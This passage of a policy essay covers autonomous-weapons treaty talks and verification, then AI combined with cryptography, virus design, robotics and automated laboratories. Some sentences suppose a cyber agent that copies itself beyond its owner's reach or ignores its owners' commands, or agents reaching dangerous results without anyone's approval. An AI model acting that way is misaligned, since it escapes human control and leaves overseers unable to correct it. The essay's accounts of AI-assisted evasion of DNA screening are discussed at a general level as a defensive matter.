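Counts of supporters vary for similar reasons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries worldwide that favour a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. At the midpoint of the conference, it counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, though these states might not accept the result.

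The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" alone matters less than campaigners suggest. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. However, that committee's mandate named a convention from the start, while the Geneva text names only an "instrument", and Russia can block it again in 2028.

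States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and several European states that border Russia have left the mine treaty since 2025 because they want mines for defence. A treaty without the main military powers could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would not restrict the armies that use them most.

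### Is existing law enough?

Russia and several other military powers argue that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Their reasoning is stronger than critics usually admit. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. A list of specific limits could become outdated within a few years, or rule out a weapon that would have spared civilians. A government willing to ignore the existing law would probably ignore a new treaty too.

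The majority replies that the drafters of those rules assumed a person would judge each attack. The law doesn't specify how large a search area may be or how long a commander's judgment stays valid after launch. Even experts who accept the same duties disagree about when an autonomous attack begins.

One way to test the claim would be to ask the governments that make it about specific cases, such as whether an officer may send the truck-hunting drone over a busy road for an hour at its low threshold. If they all answered no, they would give up little by writing that down. If their answers differed, the existing law would be less clear than they claim.

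This test wouldn't settle whether to adopt the proposed ban on targeting people, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets. A weapon that reliably killed only soldiers who were still fighting could comply with existing law but would still be illegal under the first tier. Supporters of the ban therefore have to rely partly on the argument about human dignity, or on doubts that any machine could recognise surrender.

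### What counts as control

Negotiators also disagree about whether people must be able to exercise "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment." The difference matters in practice for a drone that nobody can contact after launch.

The ICRC's second tier would allow some such drones if a person exercised control beforehand by restricting them to a narrow type of target, a small area and a short time. American policy also allows a commander to exercise judgment before launch, but sets no fixed limits of this kind. The two sides are closer on this question than they appear from their slogans, and they could negotiate numerical limits on time and area.

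The June memorandum contains a definition that may be stricter than either. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone without a radio while it is flying. Pentagon lawyers could argue that a second drone can inspect the results and engineers can correct the software before the next flight. That would satisfy the wording, but it would not help anyone the first drone hit by mistake. The revised directive must be consistent with this part of the memorandum, so the Pentagon will have to choose between these readings.

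### Can anyone verify a ban?

Treaties on physical weapons often rely on things inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which take months to build and are visible from space. In an autonomous weapon, the banned feature may be a software setting. An inspector who took apart one of Anduril's Altius drones, for example, would find the same camera and computer whether or not an operator had to approve each attack.

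If inspectors could also read the software, checking 100 drones at random would give them a 63% chance of finding a banned version carried by 1% of a large fleet. But a government planning to cheat wouldn't install the banned version in peacetime. It could keep the file on a server and send it to every drone on the first night of a war, so even inspecting the whole fleet beforehand would find nothing.

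Engineers could prevent a simple update from removing a drone's human operator by keeping the warhead locked until a chip receives a coded approval for that particular attack. This wouldn't prove that a person had sent the approval, because a program at headquarters could send the codes. Tamper-resistant logs could show afterwards how long each decision took. If 64 approvals arrived within one second, no person could have considered them separately. Governments would have to agree to hand over these logs, and few would do so in the middle of a war.

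If investigators can read the memory of a wrecked drone, they may find that developers trained it to recognise people, which would be evidence of a breach of the first tier of the proposed rules. The proposed limits on area and time are much harder to check, because investigators need the mission file.

Critics of a treaty conclude that law-abiding armies would give up an advantage while others cheated. The history of biological weapons supports them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret programme. Supporters can point out that most of the law of war has no inspectors either. Nobody checks in advance that soldiers will spare prisoners, but the rule against killing them shapes training and lets courts punish those who break it. I think that comparison is fair for a ban on particular uses. It is less reassuring for a ban on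 capability, because an army that suspects its enemy of hiding a software update has a strong reason to prepare its own.

### The blinding-laser precedent

The precedent preferred by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the 1995 Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. It shows that the CCW can be used to ban a weapon in advance, and that a ban can succeed without inspections. The protocol has no verification system, yet blinding lasers have not become a normal part of war.

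A ban on autonomous weapons would differ from the ban on blinding lasers in several ways. The laser protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they valued, such as those for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Blinding soldiers also offered little that ordinary weapons didn't, so governments gave up little and had little reason to cheat. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it solves problems armies care about a great deal, such as jamming and a shortage of pilots.

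Diplomats also negotiated the ban on blinding lasers when only a few prototypes and early products existed, whereas Russia has already used drones that appear to select their own targets. The laser ban is therefore decent evidence that states could agree on a narrow first-tier ban, perhaps on weapons designed to hunt people. It is much weaker evidence that they will accept limits on drones they already depend on.

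The laser protocol also suggests how a narrow ban might be worded. The phrase "specifically designed" makes a weapon's purpose the test, and investigators can sometimes establish purpose from training data, manuals and advertising. But a ban worded this way would not cover a general-purpose drone that a unit later uses against people, just as the protocol does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident.

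### Why cyber agents are mostly left out

An autonomous cyber agent could fit the UN description of an autonomous weapon that Jurist cites. But diplomats in Geneva mostly discuss drones, guns and missiles, because their talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a 2017 report on the overlap between autonomous weapons and cyber operations, covering both software that acts autonomously in networks and cyberattacks on autonomous weapons. It noted that states were discussing autonomy and cyber operations in separate forums, and they still are. The UN's cyber talks have produced voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but none of them requires a person to approve what an agent does.

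Cyberattacks on weapons are a reason to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with those on cyber operations. An intruder could make a drone that complied with all the rules break them by changing its target list, and its owner might not find out until the drone attacked.

Governments have reasons to discuss autonomous weapons and cyber operations separately. Intelligence agencies run many cyber operations in secret and in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict usually doesn't apply. States also disagree about whether deleting data counts as an attack. Adding these disputes to the weapons talks, where states couldn't agree on the word "negotiate", would probably slow the talks further.

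The two-tier idea would transfer only partly to cyber operations. Software can be limited to certain types of target, as Stuxnet's narrow trigger showed, and an expiry date can limit how long it runs. A geographic boundary would do little to constrain an agent that can cross three countries in an afternoon. The proposed ban on targeting people would seldom apply, because an agent that shuts down a hospital's network is aimed at computers even if patients die. For cyber agents, the first tier would need a different test, such as whether the agent can copy itself beyond its owner's reach.

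The June memorandum may come closer to such a rule than anything agreed at the UN. It requires every AI technology that US national security agencies adopt to be controllable, with no exception for cyber operations. An agent that spread through an enemy's network and stopped responding to its owners' commands would seem to violate that requirement. But the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court, and a later president could withdraw it unilaterally.

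## What happens when AI is combined with other disciplines?

Diplomats can restrict only the weapons and software they can describe, and AI keeps expanding what people could build. Much of this expansion comes from combining AI with another field, such as cryptography, biology or chemistry. The result can be a disruptive technology, meaning one that changes actors' capabilities quickly enough to upset existing defences, institutions or balances of power.

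### Search, expertise and harmless parts

Some combinations are disruptive because AI can search a space too large for people to search. ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria, has a genome of 5,386 DNA letters. Each position can hold one of four letters, so the number of possible genomes of that length has 3,243 digits. Almost none of these genomes would work, and nobody could find the ones that would by trial and error. But a model that has learned the patterns in real genomes can generate a short list worth testing.

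AI can also replace a scarce expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one motivated person with AI could do what once took teams of experts. How much this matters depends on the rest of the project. Suppose an armed group that wants drones that recognise targets has a 10% chance of writing software that works, a 50% chance of getting the parts, a 40% chance of building reliable drones and a 50% chance of getting them near a target. If these chances are independent, the group has a 1% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of writing working software to 90%, the overall chance rises to 9%. Even if the software were certain to work, the overall chance would be only 10%, because the other steps are as hard as before.

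Other combinations use parts that are harmless on their own. The plywood, camera and small computer in Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drone all have civilian uses, so a government that checks each product separately may not notice that together they can make a weapon.

### NATO's list of combinations

NATO keeps a list of what it calls emerging and disruptive technologies. According to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), the list includes autonomy, AI, space, hypersonics, quantum technologies, and biotechnology and human enhancement. NATO has since added new materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications, and dropped data, which it considers mature. These nine technologies form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, too many for anyone to study all of them closely.

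NATO's 2020 report on trends to 2040 highlighted several combinations of technologies. Army Technology's *AI, data, space and hypersonics set to be strategic disruptors* lists six, three of which include AI: with data and autonomy, with data and biotechnology, and with data and materials. NATO expected it to take another 10 to 20 years for armed forces to feel the full effects of quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials.

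NATO STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* predicts that synthetic biology will drive the next technological revolution within 20 years. It also reports that combining AI with robotics and autonomous systems already gives armed forces more options, especially for hostile acts short of open war. It is advice from NATO's science organisation, not the alliance's official position. Its forecasts are useful for deciding what to watch but hard to prove wrong. The outer date for biotechnology has moved from 2040 in an earlier edition to 2045, and almost nothing that happens this decade could refute either forecast.

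### The December cryptography findings

Cryptography is unusually exposed to machines that are good at mathematics. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is safe only while nobody can quickly work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to make a key. Nobody has proved that this is hard. People trust RSA because skilled mathematicians have attacked it for decades without success, but AI gives attackers a new method. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements based on different mathematical problems, called post-quantum standards because they should also resist future quantum computers.

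AI companies announced three sets of findings in the second half of 2026, and early reports often confused the last two.

| Announced | What AI found | Details public? | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | Yes | None |
| 30 November | A theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards | Yes | None in practice |
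| 5 December | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | No | Not public, but no immediate threat according to the companies |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July findings: an attack on HAWK and another on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. The HAWK attack took Claude about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

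The November attack is faster than known methods only in theory. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking the encryption in use would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements. Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, but still ranks them among the strongest available. NIST has a backup standard built on different mathematics.

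The December weaknesses are the ones that matter for systems in use now. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

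They have not named the algorithms either. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government will say whether the flaws only weaken the mathematics or break it completely. The difference is huge. Suppose a computer can carry out a billion billion (10¹⁸) attack steps each second.

| Steps the attack needs | Time on that computer |
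|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |

A discovery that cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would make the attack about 270 million times faster but still useless in practice. A second discovery of similar size would then break the system.

The public hints don't show which of these cases applies. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break the standard version of RSA. The two accounts are compatible if the findings weaken RSA without breaking it, or if Prince was being cautious.

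The discovery has some outside confirmation. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling it new and valid. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

### Who gains when encryption weakens?

People still do important parts of this work, including checking the results. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify, because even when a computer can check a formal proof of it, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem describes the real problem.

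Replacing the old cryptography is the much larger job. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency responsible for protecting the most sensitive government networks, told the operators of those networks to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these networks must be quantum-resistant from 1 January, and that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own transitions in the first half of 2027.

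AI probably helps defenders more than attackers for messages sent after the switch to post-quantum encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because engineers are already choosing new algorithms and can reject weak ones before anyone depends on them. HAWK is an example. Ordinary users also get much of the protection automatically. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of UK internet traffic.

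Attackers gain more from messages they have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A standard rule of thumb, from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, is that some secrets are exposed if

years the secret must last + years until the switch is complete > years until an attack works.

Suppose military plans must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 4 years, and a practical attack on the old encryption arrives in 8. If an adversary records the encrypted plans as they are sent, a plan sent today will be exposed for the last 2 of its 10 years, and one sent just before the switch will be exposed for the last 6. Updating the encryption later can't protect the recorded copies.

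People also disagree about whether the research should continue. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026). In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. This is a strong argument against banning the search for flaws, but a weaker one for searching as fast as possible, because each unpublished flaw is a secret that somebody can steal, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's hacking tools.

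### Viruses that a model designed

In 2025 King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the first complete viral genomes designed by AI, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Their models had learned from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. Starting from the virus ΦX174, the team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory and found 16 that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame three bacterial strains that resisted ΦX174.

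A success rate of about 5% is remarkably high for a search space of that size. But ΦX174 is one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, and the designs drew on its known structure. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The work therefore doesn't show that a model could design a human pathogen, which is a much harder problem. People chose the goal, filtered the designs, made the DNA and ran the tests.

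Doctors could use such viruses to treat infections by bacteria that no longer respond to antibiotics. Defenders are in a worse position against diseases that spread between people. Designing a vaccine can take days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it takes months, and an attacker would not need a regulator's approval.

One defence is for companies that make synthetic DNA to compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Many refuse suspicious orders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, and found that existing screening software missed many of the redesigned proteins. They told the software's makers before publishing. The updated software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

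That case is fairly encouraging, because the defenders found the vulnerability first and fixed most of it. It also shows that combining AI with another discipline can weaken a safeguard without altering the safeguard itself. The screening software still recognised what was on its lists as well as before, but AI had increased the number of dangerous things that didn't resemble anything on them.

### General models in machines

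Factory robots used to need an engineer to program each task. A general model can do some of that work by turning camera images and instructions in words into the robot's movements. In a proof of concept reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Language models not built for robotics are further behind. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

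A 96% success rate is good for packing parts, because a worker can pick up what the robot drops, but poor for a long unsupervised task. A robot with a 96% chance of success at each of ten consecutive steps completes all ten only 66% of the time. The simulated result does not account for worn joints, wet floors or people trying to trip the robot.

People still do the physical work of building, charging and repairing the machines. Attack and defence seem to gain about equally, since a machine that can carry a wounded soldier over rubble can also carry explosives. However, general models may introduce their own errors into the machines, as some did with the simulated robot arm in Alt's experiments.

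### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In an automated laboratory, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to pick the next experiment. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make protein production cheaper. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the system tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. People still prepared and loaded materials and looked after the equipment.

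Checking results can be harder than producing them. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. The robots had worked, but the laboratory's analysis software had overstated their success, often by mistaking disordered forms of known compounds for new ones.

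*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a drug-design program, when redirected to look for toxicity, generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The team made none of them. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to get the ingredients, make the substance safely and deliver it. An automated laboratory could eventually do some of that work, so its owners' control over what it may make matters more than how capable the design software is.

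Combining AI with other disciplines can help defence a lot, for example through better filters, sensors and medicines. But a new filter has to reach soldiers and hospitals before it protects anyone, whereas an attacker may need only one batch of a chemical or biological agent.

### Results that arrive before anyone has judged them

Combining AI with other disciplines becomes harder to manage when nobody approves the steps. The model's work on HAWK took about 60 hours. A run of that length could start on Friday evening and finish by Monday morning, before a weekly review meeting could discuss whether to attempt it. Anthropic's researchers had chosen cryptography as the subject, so people did judge the goal. An agent team with a broader goal, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's communications, could reach a similar result without anyone having decided to pursue it. The result would then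 be hard to suppress, because people can't be made to forget a mathematical idea and it is difficult to delete every copy of a file.

Volume is also a problem in a laboratory. If a safety officer spent one minute on each of the 36,000 mixtures in the GPT-5 experiment, the review would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Realistically, people have to set limits in advance, as a commander does for a drone without a radio. A laboratory has one advantage over a drone, because its owners can lock away dangerous ingredients so that the robots can't mix them, whatever the software proposes.

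A discovery can also invalidate the safety case of a weapon already in service, meaning the documented argument that it is safe enough to use. Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous drones that accept a stop command only if it carries a valid digital signature. The safety case assumes that nobody can forge one. If an AI system finds a way to forge signatures, an enemy could stop the drones, or perhaps send them new targets. The drones would still pass all their earlier tests, because the drones themselves have not changed.

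The army could replace the signature scheme if it can update the drones. If the scheme is built into a chip, the army has to choose between using drones that an enemy might be able to command and making them reject all commands. A treaty that relied on coded approvals to prove that people had authorised attacks would have a similar problem.

The Pentagon's directive doesn't clearly cover this case. Officials could count an enemy's new ability as a change in the weapon's surroundings, which would require new reviews. But they would first have to know about the ability, and the December findings were classified or confidential for an unknown period. Engineers can prepare by making cryptography easy to replace, which they call crypto-agility. The reason, according to NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), is that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

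### Why the effects may come slowly

Sceptics can accept all these laboratory results and still expect slow change. Their best evidence concerns tacit skill, practical knowledge that people learn by doing and rarely write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

One experiment suggests that chatbots had not removed this barrier by mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling parts of virus research. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.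 The models tested are also more than a year old. Still, the trial is much better evidence about practical ability than a model's score on a written test.

Manufacturing and cost also slow progress, but much less for some weapons than for others. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that governments overestimate how much the need for expensive computing limits military AI. Ukraine uses recognition models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on the same kind of cheap Nvidia computer that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones. The paper also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These examples show that export controls on the most powerful chips will not stop simple autonomous weapons, but they don't show that the weapons recognise their targets reliably.

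Institutions are also slow to adopt new technology. Armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and change their plans, and Wilton Park notes that new technologies often go through inflated expectations and disappointment before they become productive. This delay is usually reassuring, but in cryptography it mostly hurts defenders, because they have to update millions of devices while an attacker needs only one working method. The federal government has set itself a deadline of 2030.

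The sceptical case is therefore stronger in biology and chemistry, where an attacker must make something that is hard to produce, than in cryptography, where the discovery is itself the weapon. Drones are in between, because the parts are cheap but someone still has to assemble and deliver them. Automated laboratories could weaken the case in biology and chemistry if many people gain access to them. At present the laboratories' owners can see what customers order and have a chance to refuse.

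### How well have people predicted this?

The recent record suggests that most forecasters underestimate AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

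These forecasts mainly covered things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. Being wrong about FrontierMath doesn't mean that forecasters are equally wrong about how soon a laboratory result becomes a weapon. The novices' results in the biology trial show that test scores can run far ahead of practical effects.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% with stricter screening of DNA orders and safeguards on the models. Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. Nobody can yet check their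 risk estimates, because an event with a 1.5% yearly chance will usually not happen for decades.

Forecasts of surprising combinations are even harder to score, because scoring requires a precise question set in advance. Few people in 2024 would have thought to ask whether two companies would separately find secret flaws in internet cryptography before 2027. Broad warnings appeared closer to the event. In September 2026, three months before the companies' announcement, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. But Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK six weeks before that warning, and nobody has counted how many similar warnings about other fields did not come true.
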